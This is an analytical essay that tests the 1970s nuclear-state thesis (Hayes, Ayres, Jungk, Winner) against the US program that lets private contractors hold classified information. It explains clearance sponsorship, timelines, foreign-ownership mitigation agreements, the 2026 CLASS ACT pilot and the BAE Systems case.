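# Cleared Defense Contractors and Bounded Secrecy: Private Firms, the Nuclear-State Thesis and AI Laboratories

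## The claim that nuclear technology requires an authoritarian state

The nuclear-state thesis is the claim that a society cannot secure nuclear technology without authoritarian control, or that trying to secure it pushes the society strongly toward such control. Critics of nuclear power in the United States and West Germany developed the thesis in the 1970s, when governments and utilities planned to build many reactors. Their argument was more about theft and sabotage than radiation leaks. A small group could turn stolen plutonium into a bomb, so the plutonium needs guards. The guards need to know who might steal it, and it is hard to say where their investigation should stop. The same reasoning applies to any technology whose theft could do great harm, so it matters to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

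Thousands of private firms in the United States hold military secrets under government rules, and the country still has elections, courts and a free press. This seems to be evidence against the thesis that nuclear technology requires an authoritarian state, but how strong it is depends on the version of the thesis, because its proponents did not all make the same claim.

### The thesis in its own texts

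Denis Hayes, who had coordinated the first Earth Day in 1970, made the claim most bluntly in *Rays of Hope* (Hayes, 1977): "The increased deployment of nuclear power facilities must lead society toward authoritarianism." He added that safe reliance on nuclear power as the main source of energy "may be possible only in a totalitarian state". Hayes stated the trend toward authoritarianism flatly but hedged the claim about a totalitarian state with "may".

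Hayes argued that preventing plutonium theft would require the police to watch and infiltrate every dissident organization and a paramilitary force to guard the whole fuel cycle. In 1974 American carriers made 372 shipments of plutonium, about 1,600 pounds in total, under security he thought inexcusably lax. Ordinary freight loses about 1 percent of its goods, and the same share of the plutonium he expected to pass through the industry by 2020 would have been enough for 400,000 small bombs. He also argued that no one could identify the thieves in advance, just as no one had expected South Moluccan extremists to hijack a Dutch train in 1975.

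Hayes also addressed the objection that nuclear power had so far got by without such measures. He granted that a country could carry on with the light precautions of the time, but argued that it would eventually suffer a nuclear disaster, and that the public itself would then demand repression. This makes his version of the claim hard to test, because he can always reply to the example of a free society with reactors that the disaster has not happened yet.

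*Rays of Hope* also argues that reactors tie up so much capital that a country cannot afford to abandon them, and that power then passes to a remote technical elite whose decisions the public cannot follow. This second argument has little to do with theft. It is an objection to large technical systems in general, and the record of how well anyone keeps secrets would not settle it.

Others had connected plutonium with lost liberties before Hayes. Environmental Action's *Plutonium recycle or civil liberties?* (1974) argued that people could not have both plutonium recycling and civil liberties. The most careful version of the argument appeared in a law review a few months later. Russell Ayres's *Policing Plutonium* (1975) asked what American courts would do if utilities began to use plutonium as an everyday reactor fuel, and it took up the problem in the order in which the authorities would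 meet it.

Ayres expected the security measures to begin with the workforce. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated the industry, allowed a plant's records to be off by 0.5 percent of its plutonium, so an employee could gradually steal enough for a bomb without exceeding the permitted error. Employees therefore had to be screened for trustworthiness, and in 1974 Congress had authorized inquiries into their "character, associations, and loyalty". Ayres saw an early example of such screening at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma run by the Kerr-McGee company. Managers there gave workers lie-detector tests and asked whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters, had taken part in anti-nuclear activities or had slept with a colleague. Workers who refused the test were moved to menial jobs.

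A report written for the AEC also recommended infiltrating groups outside the plant that might try to steal nuclear material, and Ayres found little in the case law to prevent this. Wiretaps required a judge's warrant, at least in ordinary criminal cases, but judges refused none of the 816 applications in 1971 and only five of the 860 in 1972.

The worst intrusions on civil liberties would come after a successful theft of plutonium. Well-wrapped plutonium gives off too little radiation for instruments to detect from the street, so searchers would have to enter houses. The Supreme Court had already allowed area-wide warrants for building inspections, and Ayres expected judges to stretch that precedent to cover a search for a hidden bomb. Curfews, military detention and martial law might follow.

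The pressure on civil liberties comes from a comparison judges would have to make repeatedly, between one person's privacy and the safety of a city. Ayres saw that when the possible loss is that large, a measure that lowers the chance of theft only slightly can still seem justified, and so can the next one. He foresaw pressure for a central authority free of the usual checks, and wrote of a "nuclear priesthood" that might replace ordinary law enforcement. But he was describing pressure and what courts would probably allow, whereas Hayes had written "must". Ayres recommended only that the government weigh the harm to civil liberties before it licensed the fuel, because afterwards the case for each infringement would be too strong to resist.

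He conceded that private nuclear companies had worked under safeguards for two decades "without posing serious threats to civil liberties", but he gave this little weight because everyone agreed that those safeguards were too weak for the new hazard. He also conceded that technical measures could replace some policing. Engineers could mix plutonium with highly radioactive material so that a thief could not handle it, or put the whole fuel cycle inside one guarded site. Either measure would cost more money but restrict liberty less than policing would.

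The journalist Robert Jungk gave the thesis its name when he coined the word *Atomstaat*, "nuclear state", in a speech at a rally against West Germany's Brokdorf reactor in February 1977, according to *Robert Jungk's Stand Against Nuclear Energy*, an account by the Robert Jungk Bibliothek in Salzburg. Police had used force against the protesters. Days later the Traube affair broke. The German secret service had illegally bugged Klaus Traube, who managed the company in charge of a new plutonium-fuelled reactor, because it suspected him of passing secrets to terrorist sympathizers. Jungk's supporters took the affair as proof of the thesis, and it does show how quickly suspicion can fall on an insider with doubts. But the law forbade the bugging and the press reported it, which would not have happened in a fully authoritarian state.

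Jungk (1977), in *The Nuclear State*, denied that civilian and military uses could be kept apart, writing that there was "no fundamental difference between atoms for peace and atoms for war". His distinctive argument was that a reactor's waste needs guarding for thousands of years, and that past a certain number of sites the guarding permanently changes politics. He expected the industry to search its workers' private lives for signs of instability or unorthodox living, and he expected governments, fearing both terrorism and nuclear accidents, to merge their files on citizens into a single warning system. Some of his evidence was thin. He based his prediction about vetting partly on a magazine's list of reasons why German companies in general rejected applicants, and inferred that nuclear firms would come to do the same or worse.

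By the start of the 1980s American lawyers were debating the thesis. *The Setting* (1981), from a New York University law symposium, described the industry's premium on security as "inherently hostile" to the American tradition of civil liberties. At the same symposium Shattuck (1981) placed nuclear power within the "national security state", the part of government where claims of national security restrict ordinary rights. Diamond (1981), a newspaper reporter, noted that federal policy already required barriers, alarms, surveillance and, when necessary, deadly force at nuclear sites. In *Responses*, Peter Bradford of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission complained that nearly two hours into the conference nobody had offered a working definition of "civil liberties", and he distinguished constitutional rights from those granted by statute (Bradford, 1981). The thesis cannot be tested without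 settling which rights are meant, because a worker who loses a job after a background check and a citizen whose house soldiers search without a warrant have both lost something, but only the second loss looks much like authoritarian rule.

### Requiring a political order, or only suiting one

The political theorist Langdon Winner supplied the distinctions that these texts lacked. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay reprinted in a book (Winner, 1986), he quoted Hayes on the first page and asked what it could mean for a machine to have politics.

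Langdon Winner thought that when a technology is political, it is often because someone chose a design that favours one group. His best-known example is a set of low bridges on Long Island. He said the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep buses, and so poor and black passengers, off the parkways. A different planner could have built them higher. The nuclear-state thesis makes the stronger claim that, for certain technologies, no alternative design would change the politics much.

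Winner found two versions of the stronger claim. In the first, a technology *requires* a certain political arrangement in order to work, much as a car requires wheels. He meant practical rather than logical necessity, since a ship with twelve captains is logically possible. In the second, the technology is only *strongly compatible* with the arrangement. Advocates of solar power, for example, said that it suited a decentralized democracy, without claiming that it would fail under a dictatorship.

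He then asked whether the arrangement has to hold only inside the technical system or throughout society. Friedrich Engels had argued in 1872 that cotton mills and railways require strict obedience from the people who work in them, whoever the owner is. He left open what these working conditions meant for the rest of the country. The advocates of solar power and Hayes were both writing about society as a whole. Hayes made the most demanding combination of claims, that nuclear power requires a totalitarian state and that this political order extends to the whole of society.

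Winner himself limited the claim that authoritarian control is necessary to the system that manages nuclear weapons. He called the atom bomb "an inherently political artifact" because it is so lethal that it needs a rigid chain of command, closed to unpredictable influence, under any type of regime. He warned that democracies must find ways to keep the structures and mentality of nuclear weapons management from "spill[ing] over" into political life as a whole.

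That remark concedes a point to critics of the thesis, because if democracies have to contain the bomb's internal order, they might succeed. Winner was not optimistic. He doubted the long-held American assumption that the way a company treats its staff has no bearing on public life, and he cited a study in which business leaders held up the firm as a model for government, though he called such findings "far from conclusive". On nuclear power he agreed with Ayres. He wrote that nothing is required in an absolute sense, but that once the plants are running, the arguments for adapting society to them "pop up as spontaneously as flowers in the spring". He thought that people who expected better reactor design to cure the social effects were "dead wrong", but he did not show that they were. His evidence on this point is Ayres's forecast about a fuel that American utilities were not yet using.

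### The contractor program and the objection

The National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which President George H. W. Bush set up by executive order in January 1993, lets the US government hire private firms for secret work without losing control of the secrets. The government classifies information by the harm its disclosure could be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A clearance is a government decision that someone may have access to information up to one of these levels. A firm needs a facility clearance, which the government grants only after examining the firm, and the employees who do the secret work need personnel clearances. Even cleared employees may see only what their task requires, a rule known as need-to-know. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency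 (DCSA) clears and inspects most of the firms. *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program* (2026), a summary of an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, counts more than 12,500 cleared facilities under the agency. The agency acts for the Defense Department and 35 other federal agencies, and handles an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts.

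An objection to the nuclear-state thesis follows easily from these facts. Set out in premises, it runs:

1. Some technologies are so dangerous that the loss of their secrets could do grave harm to a whole country.
2. In the United States, private firms hold and guard secrets of this kind.
3. The United States has remained a democracy while they have done so.
4. If dangerous technology required authoritarian control, private firms in a democracy could not guard it.
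5. Therefore dangerous technology does not require authoritarian control.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and one sound counterexample would be enough to refute the strongest version of the thesis. It would be less effective against the weaker versions. Ayres predicted pressure on courts and legislatures, and a country can remain a democracy through decades of such pressure. A case against his prediction would have to show that the pressure was slight, or that institutions withstood it with tolerable harm. The objection does not affect Winner's claim about the bomb, which concerns the chain of command and allows the society outside it to be democratic.

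Another difficulty with the second premise is that contractors in the program mostly guard information, while the thesis grew out of fear about a material. Ayres thought that the techniques for making a crude bomb were already public and that a would-be bomb-maker lacked only plutonium. A firm that keeps a radar design secret for thirty years has done something useful, but it has not guarded the material he feared losing. The firms that handle nuclear material come much closer to his case.

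The argument depends mostly, though, on the word "guard" in the fourth premise. Firms in a democracy can hold dangerous secrets, but the two sides disagree about whether they hold them safely and under what kind of rule.

### What a counterexample must show

The contractor program counts against the thesis only if its limits held and its protection was good enough for the hazard.

The limits are those of bounded secrecy, which covers only defined information and the people who handle it, stays open to outside review, and does not spread to the rest of society. Each limit addresses a fear in the texts above. The first holds only if someone can say what is secret and who decided it, because officials can stretch a category. Jungk complained that Britain's system of press notices, once confined mainly to armaments, had come to cover civilian nuclear matters, so that a newspaper could not report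 construction faults at a reprocessing plant.

Vetting must also be limited to people who have access. The infiltrated dissidents Hayes discusses and the wiretapped suspects Ayres discusses were outsiders, and a program that needed to watch them would confirm the thesis. The Kerr-McGee case is harder because the workers questioned did handle plutonium, but the company asked them about their union and their contacts with the press. The questions must therefore also bear on the risk.

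Outside review means that someone who does not run the program, such as a court or a legislature, can examine a decision and reverse it. The formal power to do so is little proof that the review works. Judges who granted all 816 wiretap applications may have found every one justified, or they may have approved them without scrutiny. A record of reviewers sometimes overruling security officials would be better evidence.

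The last limit, that secrecy has not spread, comes from Winner. It is also the vaguest, because he worried about a mentality as well as institutions. The clearest sign that this limit had failed would be laws and court rulings that apply the program's methods to people with no access to its secrets. A general habit of deferring to security officials would also be a failure, but it would be much harder to trace to any single program.

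The second requirement comes from Ayres's concession. He granted that private safeguards had operated for twenty years without serious harm to liberty, but this did not impress him because he thought the safeguards were too weak for what was coming. A lax program is no evidence of whether liberty and security can go together, because it preserves liberty by giving up security. The same program therefore has to meet both requirements over the same years. The standard of protection also has to rise with the hazard. A loss rate that a government can tolerate for Confidential manuals would be absurd for the design of a warhead, and Hayes's arithmetic about the missing 1 percent was meant to show that almost any rate is too high for plutonium.

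Protection is the harder of the two to check. Inspectors can count only the breaches they find, so the count does not rise when a spy copies a document and leaves the original in the safe.

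## How a private firm is admitted to classified work

A private company in the United States takes on the duty to guard government secrets by agreeing to it, usually because it wants to sell something that involves those secrets. It can later withdraw. The terms on which the government admits a firm also largely determine what is secret and who decides.

Before 1993, various federal agencies ran their own industrial security programs, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Industrial Security* (2026). President Bush merged them into one, arguing in *Executive Order 12829* (1993) that redundant and overlapping requirements harmed the country's economic interests. He told the officials who would write the program's operating manual to consider the damage a leak could do, the threat of one, and the cost of each safeguard. He also created an advisory committee of contractors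 and officials.

The manual was originally a Pentagon publication that bound firms through their contracts. It became a federal regulation on 24 February 2021, under a rule in the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020). This gave its requirements the force of law, but they still apply to a firm only if it seeks access to secrets. Bush's order requires any direct inspection of a company to rest on "a contract, license, grant, or regulation", so the order alone does not let an inspector into a business that has none of these ties to the government. Of the four, "regulation" is the least restrictive for officials, since they can amend one without asking each firm to sign again.

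### Who decides what is secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, contains the current rules for classifying information. Even if disclosure would be expected to cause harm, an authorized official may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had someone else produce it or controls it. A start-up that designs a sensor with its own money and sells it to fish farms therefore has trade secrets but no classified information, even if the sensor would be useful to a navy. If the Navy then pays the company to tune the sensor against a particular enemy drone, the Navy can classify the tuning. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act makes secret from its creation, whoever creates it.

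The contractor learns what is secret from the contract. The Contract Security Classification Specification, or DD Form 254, sets out what access the work requires and what guidance applies. GAO notes that the buying agency must supply the classification guidance during the work. Employees mark new documents according to that guidance, but officials decide what information is secret.

A written specification for each contract makes it easier to notice when officials stretch the category, as Jungk complained they did. It does little to stop an agency from classifying too much at the outset, and a contractor that thinks its customer has done so has no commercial reason to object.

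### Sponsorship, papers and key managers

*Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets the admission rules. A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency that wants to buy from it, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. The number of cleared firms therefore depends on how much classified work the government wants done.

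The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct. It must not be under so much foreign influence that a clearance would be against the national interest, which DCSA judges in a separate review. It must also not pose an unacceptable risk to national security, a much vaguer condition that DCSA also judges. According to the National Law Review, DCSA resolves all doubts in favour of national security, so a firm can meet every specific requirement and still be denied a clearance.

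Once DCSA accepts the sponsor's request, the company files its founding and governance documents and a chart showing each owner's percentage stake. It also files a certificate about its foreign interests (Standard Form 328) and signs a security agreement with the government (DD Form 441). The last item is a list of the people who run the company, and officials and lawyers spend much of their time on it.

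Three roles on that list always require a personnel clearance at the same level as the firm's clearance. The senior management official is accountable for the whole facility and cannot delegate that accountability. The facility security officer directs the daily protection of secrets, and the insider-threat official runs a program to spot employees who might betray them. One employee may hold the last two posts.

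Other people, such as a majority shareholder or a director, can also influence a company. Under the eCFR's *Procedures*, the manual's section on a contractor's general duties, DCSA can require these people to hold clearances or let the company exclude them. To exclude someone, the board passes a resolution that the person will have no access to classified information and holds no position that would let them harm the classified work. A founder can own most of a company and have no right to know what some of its engineers are building. But the resolution is only a promise, and it works only if employees are willing to refuse information to someone with power over their careers.

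DCSA then decides whether to grant the clearance. A clearance lasts until it is terminated, which the company itself can request under the eCFR. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as DCSA instructs. DCSA can revoke the clearance of a firm that is unable or unwilling to protect classified information. A milder measure, called invalidation, suspends the clearance. The firm cannot take on new classified contracts but can continue existing ones if the customer agrees.

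These penalties all work through the firm's sales, which makes them very different from the police powers that Hayes expected. But the firm consents more freely when it joins than it does later, because a company that earns most of its money from classified work can leave the program only by giving up most of its business. Even after leaving, it keeps some obligations, because Bush's order defines "contractor" to include former contractors, and the program continues to cover the information they received.

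### What the firm must keep up

Of the firm's duties, the insider-threat program comes closest to what Ayres and Jungk feared. The firm must gather and report "relevant and available information indicative of a potential or actual insider threat", which could cover much of an employee's life. When federal investigators look into someone, the firm must also hand over personnel and supervisors' files on request and arrange private interviews with staff. Under the manual, such investigations may concern former employees, consultants and visitors as well as employees who handle secrets. All of these people have some connection with the firm, so this is far from the infiltration of dissident groups.

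The 2021 regulation requires employees with clearances to report foreign travel and foreign contacts themselves, and officials then assess these reports for possible threats. The firm trains these employees and inspects its own security program at least once a year. The senior management official must certify to DCSA in writing that the inspection took place and that the firm has corrected any problems found. DCSA also conducts its own inspections.

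A company with a facility clearance may store classified material on its premises only if DCSA separately decides that it can do so safely. A firm that never needs to store any can hold a "non-possessing" clearance and do its classified work at a customer's site. Computers need their own authorization. At the March 2026 meeting of the program's advisory committee, NISPPAC (2026), a DCSA official said that industry had about 4,550 active classified systems and that authorization took 64 days on average, against a limit of 90.

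Accrediting secure facilities can take much longer. An industry member told the same meeting that it still took 12 to 18 months. The committee also heard that since January 2026 contractors have been able to approve their own open storage areas, rooms where classified material may stay outside a safe, if they follow DCSA's procedures.

### A start-up from sponsorship to clearance

An imaginary start-up of forty people makes a sensor for spotting small drone boats. A cleared shipbuilder wants the start-up as a subcontractor on a Secret project and agrees to sponsor its clearance. Before the shipbuilder files the request, the start-up registers as a government supplier and chooses a security officer, because incomplete requests are a leading cause of early rejection. Its chief executive becomes the senior management official, and its head of operations takes both security posts. An investor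 on the board has no need to see classified information, so the board excludes him from access to it.

The timetable begins when DCSA accepts the sponsorship request and sends a welcome email. According to the timetable in the National Law Review, the start-up has 20 days to file its package, and DCSA checks whether it is complete between about day 20 and day 45. A common mistake is to leave authorized but unissued shares out of the ownership chart. DCSA returns a deficient package with an explanation, and the start-up has one chance to correct it. If the second version is also deficient, DCSA stops the process and the company needs a new sponsorship request.

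DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete at the first check, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post on a jobs board for people with clearances.

Even with perfect paperwork, the start-up has to wait for its two managers' personnel clearances. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gave DCSA's figures for the first quarter of fiscal year 2026 as 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret, counting only the fastest 90 percent of industry cases. DCSA has since begun to report the average of all cases, so the newer figures are not comparable. On the new count, ClearanceJobs reports 243 days for Top Secret and 176 for Secret, made up of 59 for the investigation and 117 for the decision.

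If the managers submit their forms with the package on day 20 and their cases take the average time, they will have Secret clearances at about day 196, six and a half months after the welcome email. The company should expect to wait somewhat longer, since it depends on the slower of the two cases. For Top Secret, the same calculation gives day 263, or nearly nine months.

The start-up may be able to begin earlier with an interim clearance. DCSA can grant one when the key managers have interim approval and any concerns about foreign influence have been resolved, but it has full discretion to refuse.

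These totals are estimates, because DCSA publishes no processing time for facility clearances. ISI's *The Facility Clearance Bottleneck* gives an average in the same range, 120 to 180 days or more. However, ISI is developing software to catch errors in clearance packages, so it benefits if people think the process is slow.

The official target is far shorter. In its June 2026 plan, DCSA (2026) promises to vet a firm and its foreign ties within 14 days of receiving the package in 90 percent of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. Even if DCSA met that target, our start-up would not get its final clearance within a month, because its managers' clearance cases would still be open.

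### The circular problem and the responses of 2026

The start-up in the example was lucky that a shipbuilder already wanted it. Many young companies face what a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026) calls a "catch-22". A company may have to see classified information about a threat to show that its product meets a military need. It can't see that information without a clearance, and it can't get a clearance without a sponsor that has classified work to offer. This favours established contractors, which already have cleared staff and secure rooms.

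The formal rules are less circular than this suggests, because a sponsor can put a company forward before it wins a contract, as soon as the competition itself requires access to classified information. But the sponsor must think an unproven company is worth the effort, and a clearance that takes six months comes too late for a competition that closes in three.

On 24 September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, opened a pilot program to help companies obtain facility security clearances. The program, called Classified Access to Address Critical Technology (CLASS ACT), will run for 36 months. According to Holland & Knight's *The Pentagon's New Program To Help Companies Obtain A Facility Security Clearance* (2026), the main change is that DIU sponsors companies before any specific contract requirement exists. The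 clearances are at the Top Secret level.

The first call covers only sensors and weapons for use against unmanned craft at sea, and DIU set a deadline of 13 October 2026. An applicant must never have held a facility clearance, and it must have raised at least $10 million from investors and have at least $2 million in annual revenue. Its key managers must be US citizens, it must have no backing from adversarial capital, and its technology must be close to operational use. These conditions exclude the youngest start-ups, which are the least likely to find a sponsor elsewhere.

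DIU officials explained the mechanism to DefenseScoop (*DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*, 2026). A selected company receives a low-cost prototype contract and goes through the usual process. If DCSA approves the company, DIU will "hold the clearance" for a period of years, which apparently means DIU will remain the sponsor so that DCSA does not end the clearance for lack of a current need. DCSA still decides whether to clear each company.

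DCSA's chief operating officer, Blake Moore, told the same conference that the agency now clears start-ups of this kind five to six times faster because it handles the requirements for people and premises at the same time. He did not say how long the process took before. If the usual wait is about 196 days, a process five times faster would take about 39 days, but the decision on a Secret personnel clearance alone takes 117 days on average. Either these companies' managers get priority or already hold clearances, or Moore was describing only part of the process.

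CLASS ACT makes the program easier to enter, but it also loosens need-to-know, one of the limits on secrecy. A firm ordinarily learns secrets because it has particular work to do or bid for, whereas the pilot lets it learn them to find out what work it could do. A separate track for investment firms weakens the limit further, because the need is to decide where to invest. Firms with at least $100 million available can apply. The aim is to steer their money towards classified priorities, so that they can support promising companies in the roughly two years before military funding arrives. These investors would know something about future government demand that other investors do not, without building anything for the government, though their numbers are likely to be small at first.

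Two other efforts deal with the shortage of secure rooms. In September 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, announced the Secure Space Network, a plan to build about 50 mobile rooms approved for the most sensitive intelligence information and place them at military bases and at centres that advise companies on selling to the government. DIU is arranging shared sites where companies can use classified space as they would a co-working office. MeriTalk's *DIU Launches Bridge Program to Speed Commercial Tech Adoption* reports contracts for nine commercially owned sites, in addition to four planned in Pennsylvania, and names Austin, San Francisco, Boston and New York among the locations.

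Neither scheme changes who may see secrets. A company still needs a facility clearance to do classified work in a mobile room, as a legal note at Mondaq (2026) stresses. The companies likely to gain most already have a non-possessing clearance but cannot afford a secure room of their own. Their gain will depend partly on whether the government charges them for the space, which it has not yet made clear.

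## How foreign owners are kept away from classified work

Before DCSA clears a firm, it checks whether anyone abroad could give the firm orders. Foreign investment does not rule a firm out. Under the operating manual, in the eCFR, the government aims to allow such investment wherever national security permits, because it benefits the country's industry. Officials therefore usually let a foreign owner keep the shares and profits, but give decisions that affect secrets to cleared American citizens.

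### What counts as foreign influence

In the program's terms, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. That power may come from shares, a contract or a say in who sits on the board, and it counts even if the foreign interest has never used it.

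DCSA looks for this power with the foreign-interests certificate, Standard Form 328. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328, Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*, report that the current edition took effect on 12 May 2025. The Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025) contains nine yes-or-no questions. A company must answer yes if:

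- a foreign person owns 5 percent or more of any class of its shares;
- it owns 10 percent or more of a foreign business;
- a foreign person sits on its board, holds a management post or has the power to choose the people who do;
- it has any contract or other arrangement with a foreign person, or owes one money;
- it earned 5 percent or more of last year's revenue from one foreign person, or 15 percent or more from all foreign persons together;
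- one of its managers also holds a position with a foreign person or represents one.

The ninth question covers any other foreign hold over the company. Knowingly giving a false answer is a federal crime.

According to Holland & Knight's *Are We All Clear?* (2025), the threshold for total foreign revenue used to be 30 percent. A company that earns a fifth of its revenue abroad, from many small customers, must now answer yes to the question about foreign revenue, though it could previously answer no. Contracts and debts have no minimum. In Holland & Knight's *Understanding FOCI Mitigation* (2026), the lawyer Andrew McAllister explains that the American subsidiary of a French company counts as a foreign person, so a supply contract between two Ohio firms can require a yes answer if one of them is such a subsidiary.

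When a company answers yes, DCSA looks more closely at the record of espionage against American targets, the company's record of obeying export rules, the sensitivity of the information and whether a foreign government is among the owners. The size of a stake is a poor guide to the outcome. According to McAllister, a passive investor with 40 percent may worry officials less than an investor with 25 percent and a seat on the board.

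If the foreign influence comes from a loan or a large customer, the company may have to renegotiate the debt, find other customers or separate the unit that does the classified work. If it comes from shareholders, the company needs one of the agreements below.

### The agreements, from mildest to strictest

A board resolution can be enough when the foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director and no other right to a seat. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British national with 10 percent of the voting stock. The company doesn't have to change its board. The board names the shareholder, certifies that he will have no access to classified information, and confirms to DCSA every year that the arrangement still works. He can still vote his shares, but the company may not give him a position that would let him influence its classified work. The arrangement doesn't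 bar the company from any category of classified information.

A security control agreement applies when the foreign shareholder is entitled to a board seat but Americans still control the company. DCSA's example is a Danish corporation that owns 25 percent of the company. The shareholder's representative, called an inside director, takes part in business decisions but may not see classified information. The company must also appoint at least one outside director, a US citizen living in the United States who holds a clearance and has no earlier ties to the company or the foreign shareholder. The agreement does not limit which classified information the company can access.

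Even a small foreign stake can lead to a formal agreement. BETA Technologies, which makes electric aircraft, signed a *Security Control Agreement* (2025) with the Pentagon and a holding company of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund that owned 3.8 percent of BETA's shares. The agreement requires BETA to have at least as many outside directors as inside directors. An inside director may not chair the board, and the board cannot act without an outside director present. Outside directors must put the US national interest ahead of the interests of the company and its shareholders. Except in an emergency, BETA can remove an outside director only if DCSA does not object and has approved a successor.

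The Qatari shareholder may keep ordinary protections for its investment, such as the right to block a merger or to buy new shares to maintain its percentage stake. Its other special rights lapse unless DCSA and the company's security committee consent. The sovereign fund must formally approve its own exclusion from BETA's secrets. The government of Qatar is not a party to the agreement.

A special security agreement is for companies that a foreign owner effectively owns or controls. DCSA's standard board has three outside directors, one or two cleared company officers and one or two inside directors who represent the owner. The owner keeps a direct say in the business but can't have a majority on the board. This is the first arrangement that limits what the company itself may learn. The company can handle Confidential and Secret material, but it may need special permission for "proscribed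 information". This covers Top Secret information, special access programs (secret projects with extra restrictions), intelligence that officials keep in separate compartments, communications security material such as codes, and Restricted Data on nuclear weapons and materials.

The permission is a national interest determination, a finding by DCSA that giving the company this access is consistent with US national security. Under eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, DCSA must obtain the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence's office for compartmented intelligence, the Energy Department for Restricted Data and the National Security Agency for communications security. Each has 30 days to agree, refuse or ask for more information, and a refusal blocks access only to the category that agency controls. In Section 842 of Public Law 115-232, Congress exempted companies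 with owners from certain allied countries from this case-by-case determination, though they still need the special security agreement.

Proxy agreements and voting trusts are also for companies under foreign control, and they remove the owner from the company's management almost entirely. Three cleared US citizens take over the owner's votes and join the board, and only they can elect its other members. Either arrangement may still require the owner's approval for a sale of most of the assets, a pledge of assets or stock as security, a merger, dissolution or a bankruptcy filing. Otherwise the owner only receives the profits. In a voting trust the owner also transfers legal title to the shares to the three trustees. Under both arrangements the company must be able to survive as a business without its owner.

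Under a proxy agreement, a foreign buyer has almost no say in the company, so the company can compete for any classified work, including work with proscribed information. A special security agreement gives the buyer more say, but the company may be shut out of the most secret contracts and the revenue they bring.

### Keeping the owner out from day to day

Every arrangement stricter than a board resolution requires a government security committee, a permanent committee of the board. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and any directors who are cleared company officers. The company's security officer advises the committee, and management needs the committee chair's agreement to appoint or replace that officer. This gives the security officer some protection from managers who might not want to hear about a violation.

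The company also writes a technology control plan for employees and visitors who are not US citizens, which can include distinctive badges, escorts and separate work areas. An electronic communications plan covers email, telephone and video calls. It separates the company's networks from the owner's and includes a diagram of what the two share. A further plan sets rules for any services the companies buy from each other. The two companies generally can't have offices at the same address. DCSA does not treat an agreement as final until it has approved the plans it asked for.

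DCSA meets the committee at least once a year to review the arrangement. The committee's chair also sends DCSA an annual report that must describe every breach, deliberate or accidental. The report's weakness is that the company writes it. DCSA also inspects the company as it does any cleared firm, but an inspector would struggle to detect an informal phone call between an engineer and a colleague at the parent company.

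### One firm at 4, 15 and 60 percent

Suppose the start-up that makes sensors for spotting drone boats has a Secret clearance and a million shares, 900,000 common and 100,000 preferred. A foreign investor buys 40,000 common shares. That is 4 percent of the company and 4.4 percent of the common stock, so the answer to the question on ownership is no. If the investor had bought 40,000 preferred shares instead, the stake would still be 4 percent of the company but 40 percent of the preferred stock, and the answer would be yes. In either case the company must disclose the investment agreement, because it is a contract with a foreign person. If the investor has no right to a board seat, DCSA would probably ask for a board resolution at most.

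The investor then raises the stake to 150,000 shares, or 15 percent, and receives a board seat. The start-up now needs a security control agreement. If its board had five members and the terms resemble BETA's, the board grows to seven by adding one inside director and one outside director. The start-up remains eligible for access to every category of secret. If the investor had taken the same 15 percent without a board seat, a board resolution might have been enough.

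An investor with 600,000 shares, or 60 percent, controls the company. The start-up has to tell DCSA when negotiations for such a takeover begin, and it can usually keep its clearance while it negotiates an agreement in good faith. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers more generally, may examine the deal at the same time under its own rules.

Under a special security agreement, the investor can have at most two of the six seats on DCSA's standard board, despite owning 60 percent of the shares. This agreement is enough for the start-up to continue its Secret project. If the start-up later wants a Top Secret contract, it needs a national interest determination unless its owner comes from an exempt country. The investor could instead sign a proxy agreement, which would give it no seats but let it veto a handful of major decisions and receive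 60 percent of any dividends.

### BAE Systems, Inc.

The best-known company under a special security agreement is BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of the British arms maker BAE Systems plc. It is among the Pentagon's ten largest prime contractors. BAE Systems' *Outside Directors* lists the subsidiary's 2025 sales as $18.6 billion and its staff as nearly 41,500, mostly in the United States, Britain and Sweden.

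The board of BAE Systems' American subsidiary has ten members. The British parent's chief executive, Charles Woodburn, and its finance chief, Brad Greve, hold two of the seats as its representatives. Three more members are officers of the American company. The five outside directors are a former chief of naval operations, former vice chiefs of staff of the Army and the Air Force, and former directors of the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites. The security committee draws on the outside directors and other US-based members of the board, and the company's chief security officer is responsible for carrying out the agreement, according to a biography from BAE Systems (2024).

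The separation is incomplete. Tom Arseneault, who runs the American company, also sits on the London parent's board and executive committee. A special security agreement permits this, though a proxy agreement would forbid it. The arrangement relies on Arseneault to discuss the business with his British colleagues without revealing classified information.

The outside directors are also more independent of the British parent company than of the U.S. government. All five held senior posts in organizations that buy or use what companies like BAE make. They have good reason to keep American secrets from the parent, but may be less inclined to object if the Pentagon asks for more secrecy than a contract needs.

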